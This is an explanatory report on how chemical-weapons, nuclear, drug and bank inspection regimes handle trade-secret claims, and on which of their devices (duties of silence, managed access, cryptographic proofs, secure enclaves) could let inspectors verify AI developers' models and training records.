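# Commercial secrecy and inspection: how verification regimes handle confidentiality claims, and what could work for AI models

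## What inspectors need to know and what companies want to keep secret

Inspectors checking whether a company follows a rule often need to see things the company treats as trade secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants because some ordinary industrial chemicals can also be used to make nerve agents or mustard gas. Suppose an inspector asks to see a reactor to find out whether it makes a banned chemical. It does not, but the company has spent years working out the design of the vessel and the conditions inside it, and a rival would gain from knowing them.

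In its *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tells American plants that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) may follow the process lines and look at control equipment, production logs and the outside of reaction vessels. This access could expose trade secrets. According to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, an instrument panel might show the exact temperature and pressure of a process, and residue from a valve could reveal other products made on the same line.

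AI developers face the same conflict. They guard their model weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions or more) that training produces and that make up an AI model. They also guard their training records, which are the data, code, settings, logs and intermediate copies of the model (checkpoints) that show how they trained it. An inspector checking whether a developer used forbidden data, or trained a larger model than it declared, would look at the same material a competitor would want to see. Harack wrote in *AI Verification* (April 2026) that developers generally let outside evaluators question a model and read its replies, but don't show them the weights or the training data.

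A verification regime is the rules, people and instruments that an outside body uses to check that a party keeps an obligation. The party being inspected is the host, and the party checking it is the inspector. Cryptography texts call them the prover and the verifier, and *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, uses those names for states that check each other's compliance with a treaty.

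Confidential business information is commercial or technical information, including trade secrets, that a company keeps secret because rivals would gain from it. For chemical weapons inspections, the U.S. Code defines it to include chemical structures, plant designs, operating methods and even individual sales of a chemical. Under that definition, nearly everything an inspector might want to see in a plant is confidential, so a regime that exempted all of it would leave very little to inspect.

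### Three kinds of disclosure

Companies that object to inspection usually argue that it would expose their secrets. They may mean that the inspector would learn a secret, that a rival company or a foreign state would learn it through the inspector, or that a government would make public what the inspector collected.

American law on chemical inspections accepts disclosure to the inspector but prevents disclosure to the public. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the government will give confidential business information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the body in The Hague that carries out the inspections, and to other member states where the treaty provides for it. The U.S. Code exempts the same information from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone may request government documents.

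Leaks through inspectors are harder to prevent by law, and the safeguards mostly apply to the inspectors themselves. The United States barred Cuban and Iranian nationals from inspecting its plants, according to *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections* (Brock, 2000), testimony from Congress's audit office. Inspectors also sign secrecy agreements that bind them during their employment and for five years afterwards. The U.S. Code requires a report to Congress that covers possible industrial espionage and names the parties who claim to have lost trade secrets.

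These routes should be distinguished because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. An exemption from freedom-of-information requests does not restrain an inspector who later takes a job with a competitor. A company that shows publication would ruin it has not given a reason to keep out an inspector who is bound to secrecy. The routes sometimes overlap, however. The Office of Technology Assessment noted allegations that foreign corporations systematically file information requests through American law and consulting firms. If the allegations are true, releasing information to the public also releases it to rivals.

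### Company secrets and state secrets

A company that loses a secret loses money or its market position, whereas a state may become easier to attack. Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between the transparency an inspector needs and the security a state wants to preserve. One of their examples is Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus against him.

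Protecting military secrets and protecting commercial ones involve different stakes but much the same technical problem of establishing one fact about an object while keeping the rest hidden, so a device built for warheads may be useful to a software company. Harack and colleagues argue that mechanisms good enough to reassure militaries and intelligence agencies could likely protect commercial information in most cases. It is not safe to assume the reverse. Harack considers confidential computing, a commercial technology for processing data in protected hardware, probably adequate for commercial AI models, but would not rely on it against a determined attempt by the United States or China to break it.

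It is not clear which standard should apply to the most advanced AI models. Their weights belong to companies, yet *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A month earlier, *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* (Moon, 2026) described a request from the same government to review Meta's models. Britain seems to have less access. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, would not get to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer may well come to treat its weights as a trade secret when its own government asks for them and as something closer to a state secret when a foreign government does.

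### Accommodation and surrender

A regime can respond to a secrecy objection by changing how inspectors get their information. The change is an accommodation if it protects the secret and still lets inspectors detect the violation they are looking for. If they can no longer detect it, the change is a surrender, as is giving up the inspection power altogether.

In the reactor example, the company covers its gauges and offers a sample from the production line, which the inspectors test only for chemicals on the treaty's lists. This is an accommodation if the sample is good evidence of what the reactor makes, because the inspectors can still find the weapon without learning the recipe. It would be a surrender if the company locked the building and offered nothing in exchange, and the inspectors went home.

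Treaty drafters have written versions of this test into law. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* lets states take the measures they think necessary to protect confidentiality, provided that they still meet their duty to demonstrate compliance. A member state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, and the Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires a host that gives less than full access to make every reasonable effort to clear up the suspicion in some other way. The International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol, which provides for wider nuclear inspections and was in force in 144 states at the end of 2025 (IAEA, 2026), sets a similar condition. A state may ask for arrangements to protect commercially sensitive information, but they must not prevent the agency from doing what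 is necessary to give credible assurance that the site holds no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

The nuclear wording, in the Additional Protocol, is the stricter of the two because it protects the inspectors' ability to reach a conclusion, which is what the test is about. The rule on alternative means only requires the host to make every reasonable effort, so a host can comply with it and still leave the suspicion unresolved.

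Whether a restriction is acceptable also depends on the violation inspectors are looking for. Question-and-answer access to an AI model may be enough to find out whether the model will explain how to make a nerve agent, but it is of little use for checking a rule about training data. Companies can also restrict inspectors to summaries. Some of the companies that Brock described provided summary sheets of production figures because the raw data would have revealed confidential information. A summary protects the secret, but it is good evidence only if inspectors can check it against something the company did not prepare for them.

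### The case for secrecy and the case against it

The companies' strongest argument is that they cannot get a secret back once it leaks. They may not know about the leak. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that the first sign is often a foreign competitor selling a similar product at a price that does not include the cost of the research. The company must then prove theft to win damages.

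The people best able to inspect a chemical process have usually worked in the industry, and some plan to return to it. Other inspectors come from countries where the state owns the chemical industry or has close ties to it, and they may feel pressure to collect secrets for their governments. The threat of punishment is weaker than the rules suggest, since international inspectors have immunity from prosecution. Even if the organisation waives that immunity, an inspector is unlikely to be punished unless they are within reach of a government willing to prosecute.

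The team for a trial inspection at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, included a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know the plant and was assigned to collect as much proprietary information as possible. By looking around and going through the records, the engineer learned enough to save a competitor significant time and money. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this might be a worst case because the engineer had two and a half days to concentrate on spying, had no inspection duties and was supervised less closely than the rest of the team.

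A host with something to hide will also claim secrecy, and inspectors cannot tell its claim from an honest one. This matters because inspectors mostly try to confirm that something is absent, and a violation could be in any room they cannot enter. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can easily prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but may need to produce a great deal of evidence to show that it does not. The Office of Technology Assessment also warned that violators might falsely accuse honest inspectors of espionage to intimidate them.

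Inspection seems to add only a little to companies' existing risk of losing secrets. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that bribing an employee for a formula would almost certainly be easier and cheaper than placing a spy on an international inspection team. It also found that, up to 1993, no country or plant operator had complained that the IAEA had compromised a trade secret. The first seven American companies to host chemical weapons inspections told Brock's office that they had protected their information and satisfied the inspectors.

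This record favours the inspectors, but less decisively than it appears to, because a company that does not know it has lost a secret does not complain. The record also comes from sites where inspectors left mainly with what they could see and remember. Model weights are different because nobody can memorise hundreds of billions of numbers. An inspector who sees them on a screen learns practically nothing, but one who copies the file has the whole model. If inspectors could test the weights without being able to copy them, most of the company's objection would no longer apply. Training records are more like the chemical plant, since a competent reader might remember the few settings that matter.

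### Four terms from cryptography and computing

Inspectors cannot choose to forget what they have seen, but Harack notes that programmers can write code that keeps and transmits only what the job requires, and both sides can read that code before it runs. Several proposals for AI therefore have software examine the confidential information in place of a human inspector.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the fingerprint.

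A cryptographic commitment is a published value that binds a party to a record without revealing it. If a developer commits to a training log today and hands over an altered log next year, the inspector can detect the substitution. The commitment is not evidence that the original log was accurate.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a host convince an inspector that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer might use one to prove that a particular model produced a particular answer while keeping the model's weights secret. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the leading technique in early 2025 still needed enormous amounts of extra computing and did not hide a model's architecture, the plan of its internal structure.

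A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated part of a computer that hides data even from the machine's operator. The hardware can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running, so the host and the inspector can both check that it is the one they agreed on.

The table sets these beside the older devices. Publication is a separate decision under all of them.

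| Device | What the inspector sees | What a rival could learn through the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty of silence | The secret itself | All of it, if the inspector breaks the duty |
| Managed access (negotiated access on site) | The site with sensitive things covered or withheld, and other evidence in their place | Whatever the inspector saw and remembers |
| Secure room | The secret itself, in a place that the owner or a trusted third party controls | What the inspector remembers, but no copy |
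| Information barrier (equipment that measures something secret) | An agreed result, such as pass or fail | The result |
| Cryptographic commitment | A published value, and later any record that the host opens | The contents of opened records only |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a statement is true | The statement |
| Secure enclave | The output of an agreed program, with an attestation | The output, unless someone breaks the hardware |

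## Regulators who see everything and must keep it secret

A legal duty of silence is the oldest way to reconcile inspection with commercial secrecy. The inspector sees the secret, and anyone who passes it on faces legal penalties. Drug and bank regulators in the United States rely on this duty, and companies give them formulas, trial results and loan files they would never show a rival.

### What drug makers hand over

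A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The application contains the drug's composition, the methods for making and testing it, the animal studies, and the clinical trial results, including data on individual patients. A competitor with the file would have most of what it needed to copy the product.

FDA rules divide the confidential part of this material into two kinds. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a trade secret is a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device for making a product. It must result from innovation or substantial effort and relate directly to production. The looser category, confidential commercial information, covers valuable business data that companies customarily hold in strict confidence. A method of synthesis can be a trade secret, but a customer list can only be confidential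 commercial information because it does not relate directly to production. The FDA cannot publish either kind, though regulators now publish some trial data that companies once kept to themselves.

The FDA warns a company before releasing anything the company has marked as confidential. The company then has ten working days to object and, if the agency rejects the objection, another five to ask a federal court to stop the release. The secrecy also applies inside the government. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), another federal agency must agree in writing not to pass on the FDA's confidential records, and the FDA can share certain trade secrets only where a statute specifically allows it.

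The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for any federal employee to disclose, without legal authority, a trade secret learned at work. The maximum sentence is a year in prison, and the offender also loses their job.

Inspectors needed longer to get full access to the factories. Until 1953 they had to ask the owner's permission to enter. Section 704 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which the U.S. Code reproduces with its history, shows how Congress widened their powers:

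| Year | What Congress opened to FDA inspectors |
|---|---|
| 1953 | Entry on written notice, without the owner's permission |
| 1962 | Records, processes and controls at prescription drug plants |
| 1976 | The same at plants making restricted medical devices |
| 1980 | Infant formula records, which inspectors may copy |
| 1997 | Records at plants making non-prescription drugs for people |
| 2012 | Drug plant records on request, before a visit or instead of one |
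| 2022 | Records at all medical device plants, some cosmetics records, and the records and computer systems behind clinical and laboratory studies |

The 1962 amendment also bars the FDA from demanding financial, pricing, sales, personnel or research data in a routine drug plant inspection. The exceptions are shipment data, the qualifications of technical staff, and research data on new drugs that companies must report to the agency.

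The list of exemptions does not include the formula or the manufacturing process, although a rival would want them most. Most of the exemptions accommodate companies without much hindering inspection, because information such as prices and profits rarely helps an inspector tell whether a drug is contaminated or mislabelled. The research exemption is harder to justify, because a study that a company has no duty to report could still contain a warning about its product. The exemptions do not apply to the inspection power that Congress added to the act in 2022, which extends to all records of the studies it covers. The laws against disclosing trade secrets still apply to those records.

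### Suppliers who keep secrets from their customers

A drug maker often buys its active ingredient from a supplier that may not want to reveal its manufacturing process to customers. The supplier can describe the process in a drug master file, which it submits confidentially and directly to the FDA. It then signs a letter authorising the agency to consult the file when reviewing a particular customer's application, so the customer can rely on the file without reading it.

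No law requires a supplier to create a drug master file. According to the FDA's *Drug Master Files (DMFs)*, the agency neither approves nor disapproves a master file, but reviews its technical contents when an application refers to it. The FDA's *Types of Drug Master Files (DMFs)* says a packaging manufacturer can give its information to the drug maker, or put it in a master file if it considers the information proprietary. The supplier also controls the letter of authorization (LOA). *Letters of Authorization*, a set of slides by an FDA supervisor (Johnson, 2026), gives the consequence of omitting it as "No LOA = No Review".

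Because of this secrecy, the drug maker has to answer questions about a file it can't see. In Johnson's hypothetical example, a supplier adds a second factory that the FDA has never inspected. The drug maker buys only from the first factory, but the FDA assumes it uses every facility in the file and declines to approve the drug. The supplier has to amend its letter to name the first factory before the application can succeed. This problem seems to recur in practice. According to Pink Sheet's *The FDA's Best Tips For Avoiding Drug Master File Setbacks*, the agency continues to see "hidden facilities" that appear in master files but not in the generic drug applications that rely on them.

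The master file takes up the drug maker's time, but it doesn't make the FDA less able to detect problems, since the agency knows about both factories. The same arrangement could suit a firm that sells training data to AI developers. The firm could show a regulator how it collected the data without telling its customers.

### Bank examiners

Bank examiners have wider access than drug inspectors. They may read all of a bank's books and records, including the financial data that section 704 bars FDA inspectors from seeing. Federal regulators also station resident examiners permanently at the largest banks. A company can prepare a tidy set of documents for a three-day visit much more easily than for examiners who are there all year. But examiners who spend years among a bank's staff may come to see its risks as the staff do. AI companies have recently begun to admit embedded evaluators on a similar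 principle.

Bank regulators claim they may see even a bank's correspondence with its lawyers, reasoning that a right to all of a bank's records includes the legal ones. According to JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It*, they can interview in-house lawyers in full, while privilege usually limits such interviews in investigations by the Justice Department or the Securities and Exchange Commission. Others dispute the regulators' claim. *Banking Regulators’ Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege*, for example, stresses that clients must be able to speak openly to their lawyers.

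Showing a lawyer's advice to an outsider normally risks losing the privilege that protects it. A bank that gave an examiner a memo about its legal weaknesses might have to give the same memo to the next person who sued it. Subsection (x) of *12 USC 1828* removes this risk by letting a bank give information to a bank supervisor without waiving any privilege it can claim against anyone else. The regulators also cite the subsection to support their power to demand such documents, but that argument seems weak, because the rule would be just as useful if banks handed the documents over voluntarily.

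Examiners' own reports, ratings and criticisms of a bank are also secret. They are confidential supervisory information, which regulators treat as government property, and the bank receives a copy but may not publish it. A U.S. law, *18 USC 1906*, also protects customers by making it an offence for an examiner to disclose the names of a bank's borrowers or the collateral for their loans, except to a few authorised recipients.

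The Freedom of Information Act exempts bank examination records from disclosure, but that exemption doesn't settle whether someone suing a bank can get them through a court. Judges created the bank examination privilege for those cases. According to *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn’t Work as Intended*, the privilege shields examiners' opinions, recommendations and deliberations unless the other side has a strong enough need for them. Only the regulator can assert it, so a bank can't use it to keep its examination records out of court if the regulator doesn't object.

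A bank that speaks frankly to an examiner also can't be sure the privilege will protect it, because the protection depends on what kind of lawsuit comes later. Judges created the privilege and Congress never enacted it, so federal courts apply it to claims under federal law but use state law for claims under state law. In *SBAV v. Porter Bancorp*, a court in Kentucky found that the state did not recognise such a privilege and held that records of two federal regulators were unprotected. The regulators asked it to reconsider, but the parties settled first. In *Fisher v. Ocwen Loan Servicing*, by contrast, West Virginia law would have kept the state regulator's records secret, but a federal court in Texas applied the weaker federal privilege and let the plaintiff have them.

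### The promise in the Monsanto case

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered whether this protects secrets that a company has given to a regulator.

Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data for its pesticides. It gave the data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) because it could not sell a pesticide without registering it. Monsanto sued after Congress changed the pesticide law in 1978. The new law let the EPA publish most safety data. It also let the agency consider one company's data when judging a competitor's product, after a period of exclusive use for some data.

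The Court held that trade secrets are property if state law treats them as property, as Missouri's did. They are intangible, but an owner can sell them or place them in a trust. Whether the government had taken them depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data, and the law had changed twice:

| Date of submission | What the pesticide law promised | Is use or publication under the 1978 law a taking? |
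|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | No publication of data that the company and the EPA both considered trade secrets, and no use of them for a competitor | Yes, unless arbitration gives the company enough compensation |
| From 1 October 1978 | Ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients, but no general secrecy for safety data | No |

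The three periods differed only in what the government had promised, since the data could be equally valuable and secret in each. Monsanto argued that the government could not make a licence conditional on giving up property. The Court answered that a company loses nothing it was entitled to keep if it knows the conditions and submits its data in return for the right to sell, as long as those conditions are rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

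The Trade Secrets Act did not protect Monsanto's oldest data, from before 1972. The Act punishes officials who disclose secrets without authority, and Congress can grant that authority. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed and thought that publishing this data would also be a taking.

Even where Monsanto won, it gained a right to compensation rather than secrecy. The Court overturned an order that had stopped the EPA from applying the law, because the company could seek payment afterwards. The ruling also did not limit what the regulator could see. Monsanto had not challenged the government's power to regulate pesticides, and the Court thought such a challenge would fail.

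The case also showed that a duty of silence doesn't fully protect companies. There was some evidence that officials had long used one applicant's data to assess the next applicant's product, and that the industry knew it. A competitor could then avoid the cost of repeating the research without ever reading the data. A rule against disclosure doesn't prevent this, because nothing is disclosed. Companies need a separate rule on what the regulator may use their information for, which Congress gave them in 1972.

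AI developers have begun to use the *Monsanto* ruling. According to Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, they depend heavily on trade secrecy because copyright requires a human author, which model weights lack because they come from a mathematical process. In December 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. A federal court refused to suspend the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that such general summaries threatened any trade secret. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported that xAI asked an appeals court on 18 November to reverse that ruling, and that the appeals court had not published a decision by 28 November.

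A more demanding law might fare worse in court. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, which Musser describes, an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their formulas. It is the only case in which a court has invalidated a whole statute for taking trade secrets, and the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. Musser advises legislators not to promise secrecy if they may want to publish the information later, and to give companies a way to claim compensation.

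That advice makes sense for a law meant to publish information, but an inspection regime usually needs to promise confidentiality. xAI objects to public disclosure, and Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, suggests that disclosure to regulators alone might serve some of the same public interest. A government that chooses this option will probably get more candid answers if it promises confidentiality, but under *Monsanto* it may have to pay if it later breaks that promise.

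### Two leaks and a bank failure

Officials sometimes leak confidential information. In 2014 Rohit Bansal, who had left the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for Goldman Sachs, obtained confidential supervisory documents from a former colleague still at the New York Fed. He used them to advise a bank that was a Goldman client. Goldman dismissed him and reported the matter, but New York State's financial regulator fined the firm $50 million in 2015, and the Federal Reserve fined it $36.3 million a year later. Bansal and his former colleague pleaded guilty and received probation.

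Cheng Yi Liang, an FDA chemist, made about $3.7 million from the agency's secrets without passing them to a competitor. He looked up pending drug decisions in its files and traded shares before they were announced. In 2012 a court sentenced him to five years in prison, far more than the Trade Secrets Act allows, because he had committed securities fraud.

Neither Liang nor Bansal is known to have given away a manufacturing process. As with the absence of complaints about nuclear inspectors, this doesn't prove that the formulas are safe. Liang left a record of his trades and Goldman reported Bansal, but a competitor that bought a formula would keep quiet.

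Secrecy can also protect the regulator from criticism. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. Depositors and shareholders did not know this, and the bank was not allowed to tell them. The Federal Reserve disclosed the number in its own review the following month and admitted that supervisors had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough. The supervisors had seen many of the weaknesses, so secrecy did not cause the collapse, but it meant that nobody outside could ask why the warnings remained open.

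Bank supervisors have good reason to keep such warnings secret, because publishing them could start the panic that supervisors want to prevent. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors withdrew $42 billion in a single day when they panicked. This reason is specific to banks. A drug factory or an AI developer has no depositors, so a regulator could publish how many warnings the company had open, and for how long, without causing a run or revealing how the product works.

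### Why it weakens between rival states

Drug makers and pesticide companies give regulators their secrets because they can't sell their products otherwise. Monsanto kept expanding its research and submitting data after 1978, although it knew the EPA might publish the data. Even drug master files, which suppliers submit voluntarily, depend on this incentive, because the suppliers' customers need FDA approval. An AI developer that can release a model without anyone's permission has much less to gain from giving a regulator access.

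The penalties must also deter people from selling what they learn. The threat of a year in prison and a lost career may be enough when the secret is one step in making a tablet, but it is less likely to deter someone from selling the weights of a leading AI model, which a buyer could use immediately and a foreign government might pay a fortune for. FDA inspectors may copy the study records they examine. If AI inspectors could copy weights too, a regulator that kept copies from several developers would become an obvious target for thieves.

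Within one country, the government that employs the inspector can also prosecute the inspector and compensate the company. This protection is already weaker when regulators share information across borders. Under *12 USC 3109*, before American bank regulators share information with a foreign authority, they must obtain, to the extent necessary, its agreement to keep the information confidential as far as applicable law allows. Friendly supervisors have a reason to honour such agreements, because each will need the other's information again.

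Rival states have no such reason to trust each other's inspectors. If an inspector stole a company's secrets, the government best placed to punish the theft might be the one that had ordered it, and the company could not count on that government's courts for compensation. The promise of confidentiality that decided the *Monsanto* case protected the company because an American court could make the American government pay for breaking it. A host that expects no such remedy will try to limit what the inspector sees.

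## What drug regulators may publish

When a regulator reviews a company's confidential information and doesn't publish it, outsiders have to take the regulator's conclusions on trust. Doctors and researchers have therefore asked drug regulators to publish some of the evidence. In Europe the dispute has mostly been about clinical study reports, the full accounts of individual trials, which can run to thousands of pages, compared with ten for a journal article. In the United States the dispute is now about the letters in which the FDA explains why it will not approve a drug.

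### The Tamiflu reports

In the 2000s governments stockpiled Tamiflu, an influenza drug made by Roche, partly because they expected it to prevent complications such as pneumonia. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, had endorsed that claim. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that Cochrane had relied on a paper pooling ten Roche trials, eight of which had never appeared in full in a journal.

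The Cochrane reviewers asked Roche for the data. Roche wanted them to sign a secrecy agreement first, and they refused. They had more success with the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union. The EMA began releasing trial reports on request in 2010, after the European Ombudsman rejected its reasons for withholding reports on two slimming drugs from Danish researchers. The reviewers got more than 25,000 pages on Tamiflu from the agency, but its files were incomplete. Roche handed over 77 full reports in 2013.

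Cochrane's 2014 review found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, but found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. A Roche-funded analysis in the *Lancet* a year later found fewer hospital admissions among patients with confirmed influenza. The reports didn't end the argument, but both sides could now argue from the trials. The FDA had been cautious all along, and its approved label said that Tamiflu had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications. Without the reports, outsiders had little way to judge whether the label or the published paper was right.

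### Two lawsuits and Policy 0070

EU law gives the public a right to documents held by EU bodies, with an exception for commercial interests. Competitors can use that right as easily as academics can. The Belgian company UCB asked the EMA for trial reports on AbbVie's arthritis drug Humira, and Boehringer Ingelheim asked for the reports on InterMune's lung drug Esbriet. AbbVie and InterMune sued in 2013 to stop the agency from complying. A judge froze the release in April, and the Court of Justice overturned the freeze in November and sent the matter back. AbbVie withdrew in 2014 after the agency accepted a redacted version of its reports. InterMune later dropped its case too, so neither suit settled the law.

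Under Policy 0070, adopted in October 2014, the EMA publishes the reports behind a new application once the authorities have decided on the drug, without waiting for a request. The company first sends in a copy marking the passages it wants to hide, with a table justifying each one. It must show that each passage is not already public and that publication could undermine its legitimate economic interests. The agency generally does not consider clinical results commercially confidential. It accepts or rejects each proposal and gives reasons, and a company that still disagrees can ask a court to block publication. A separate anonymisation process protects patients' identities.

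The reports also come with terms of use. Anyone who registers may read them on screen, and researchers who identify themselves and have no commercial purpose may download them. Nobody may use them to support an application to sell a drug, the kind of free-riding that Monsanto sued over. The terms are probably better at restraining a large European competitor, which has a reputation and assets to lose, than a small firm applying for approval on another continent.

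Companies had few secrets they could defend under this procedure. The EMA's report on the first year of publication, to October 2017, covers about 1.3 million pages on 50 medicines. The agency accepted 24% of the commercial redactions that companies proposed, and the accepted redactions affected roughly one page in ten thousand. The low acceptance rate may partly reflect companies asking for more than they expected to get. The small share of pages affected is stronger evidence, because companies could have proposed more redactions.

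### The European court rulings

Two companies then tried to have whole reports treated as secret. PTC Therapeutics objected to the release of a trial report on Translarna, its drug for a muscle-wasting disease, and MSD Animal Health objected to the release of toxicology studies on a flea and tick treatment for dogs. They argued for a general presumption of confidentiality, which lets an institution refuse a request without examining each document. EU courts had already allowed this presumption for some other files, such as those on company mergers. Gerard Hogan, the advocate general who advised the Court of Justice, agreed with the companies.

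In January 2020 the Court held that the EMA had no obligation to presume the reports confidential. A company that wants a passage withheld must identify it and explain how releasing it would harm the company's commercial interests, and the risk must be reasonably foreseeable rather than hypothetical. PTC had argued mainly that the report was valuable as a whole. The EMA had already removed some details on its own initiative, including batch numbers and the method for measuring the drug in patients' blood.

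By the time it won, the EMA had stopped publishing most new reports. It suspended Policy 0070 in December 2018 because it lost staff when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam. It still published reports on Covid-19 medicines, and people could still request individual documents. It restarted the policy in September 2023, beginning with drugs that contained new active substances. The staff shortage had delayed most reports for almost five years, longer than the months for which AbbVie and InterMune had delayed a few.

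### Rejection letters in the United States

The FDA sends a company a complete response letter when it finishes reviewing an application and cannot approve the drug in its present form. The letter lists the deficiencies and may recommend fixes. For decades the agency generally released these letters only after it had approved the drug, so a company whose drug remained unapproved could choose what to tell the public about the rejection.

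In 2015 FDA researchers compared 61 rejection letters with what the companies had announced. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, a column by the president of an advocacy group, reports that the press releases reflected only 93 of the agency's 687 reasons. According to the FDA, companies left out 85% of its concerns about safety and efficacy and about 40% of its calls for a new clinical trial. Bloomberg (2025) noted that they announced nothing about almost one rejection in five. The 85% figure counts a minor query and a failed trial equally, so it may make companies look more evasive than they were. That objection doesn't apply to the omitted calls for new trials, because a new trial can delay a drug by years.

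In 2010 an FDA task force proposed publishing the letters, but the agency did not act on the proposal. Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA during President Trump's first term, favoured publication but gave up the idea. He later wrote that the obstacle was the need for staff to redact the letters, never industry's objections.

Marty Makary, his successor in Trump's second term, went ahead. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters for drugs it had since approved. The step was modest because many of the letters were already in an FDA database, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Will Share Rejection Letters Drugmakers Often Conceal* (2025). In September the FDA released 89 more, about pending or withdrawn applications, and promised to publish new letters promptly after sending them.

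The September release was legally much riskier. A 1985 regulation bars the FDA from disclosing even that an unapproved application exists, unless that is already public. Such a disclosure can show rivals which disease a company is working on and how far along it is. The FDA published these letters without changing the regulation. According to CSPI (2026), a consumer group that supports wider disclosure, the agency used to say it would have to change the regulation first.

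In April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling filed a petition with the FDA for a drug company it did not name. Of 127 published letters about unapproved drugs, the firm found at least 36 about applications that nobody had publicly disclosed. In at least 61 cases the rejection had not been public, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA citizen petition calls on agency to tighten up CRL disclosure practices*. The firm argues that the releases break federal secrecy laws and that publishing a trade secret this way would also be an unconstitutional taking of property. It asks the FDA to stop, or at least to consult companies first. Dickos and Butler (2026), in *CRL Release Update*, point out that a lawsuit is awkward because a company would have to go to court publicly to keep its application secret.

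### A policy that keeps stopping

The FDA stopped releasing letters that same month, though the health department did not confirm the pause until July. Fierce Biotech (2026) reported that the agency then posted 14 new letters within days. BioCentury counted 16 in *FDA resumes CRL releases, citing ‘commitment to transparency’* (2026). A spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that the pause was over and the agency had been improving how it reviewed and redacted the letters. By then Makary had left. On 12 November, Liu (2026) reported that the releases seemed to have stopped again, in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.

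A new rule could give the policy a firmer basis. According to the government's regulatory agenda, it would "eliminate the longstanding presumption" that an application's mere existence is confidential. The FDA would still redact trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details. *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency planned to propose the rule in October, and adds that agencies often miss such dates, sometimes by years. Some reports in July wrongly described the rule as already proposed. There was no sign of a published proposal by early December 2026. The 1985 regulation would stay in force while the FDA considered comments on a proposal. In April, Makary asked Congress for explicit authority to release information from the letters, which suggests that the agency was not sure it already had enough.

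### Who redacts, and what companies object to

The FDA has two procedures for redacting a company's information, and the stricter one does not apply to the rejection letters:

| | EMA, Policy 0070 | FDA, information requests | FDA, rejection letters since September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes redactions | The company | The FDA, after which the company may object | The FDA |
| Who decides | The EMA | The FDA | The FDA |
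| What justifies a commercial redaction | Likely harm to the company's economic interests | A trade secret, or business information customarily kept confidential | The same |
| Can the company go to court before publication? | Yes | Yes | Only if it learns of the release in time |

*FDA's Evolving Complete Response Letter Disclosure Practices*, a guide from the law firm Morgan Lewis, says the FDA often used to consult companies about complicated records. It also warns that a company may have little practical remedy once a secret has been disclosed. Consultation would reduce the mistakes, but Dickos and Butler doubt the petition's claim that it would save the agency work, because officials would still have to draft the redactions and then argue about them.

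FDA staff routinely redact manufacturing problems and leave most clinical and statistical criticism visible. *CRLs Today, (Potential) Lawsuits Tomorrow* (Dickos, Butler and Wicks, 2025) objects that a trial's design can be as valuable as a manufacturing process, since a company may spend years choosing what to measure and how to analyse it. The paper also notes that the FDA blacked out the names of the officials who signed the 89 letters, citing an exemption for trade secrets and commercial information. An official's name is neither, so regulators too can stretch a secrecy claim when they don't have to justify it.

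Companies mainly object that competitors will learn from mistakes they did not pay for. The FDA agrees that other developers will learn from the letters but presents this as a benefit, because patients gain nothing when a second company repeats a badly designed trial. Both are right that competitors will learn. But this puts the first company at a disadvantage, and patients are also harmed if publication makes companies less willing to attempt difficult drugs. The petition predicts such a loss of innovation, but the policy is too recent for anyone to have measured it.

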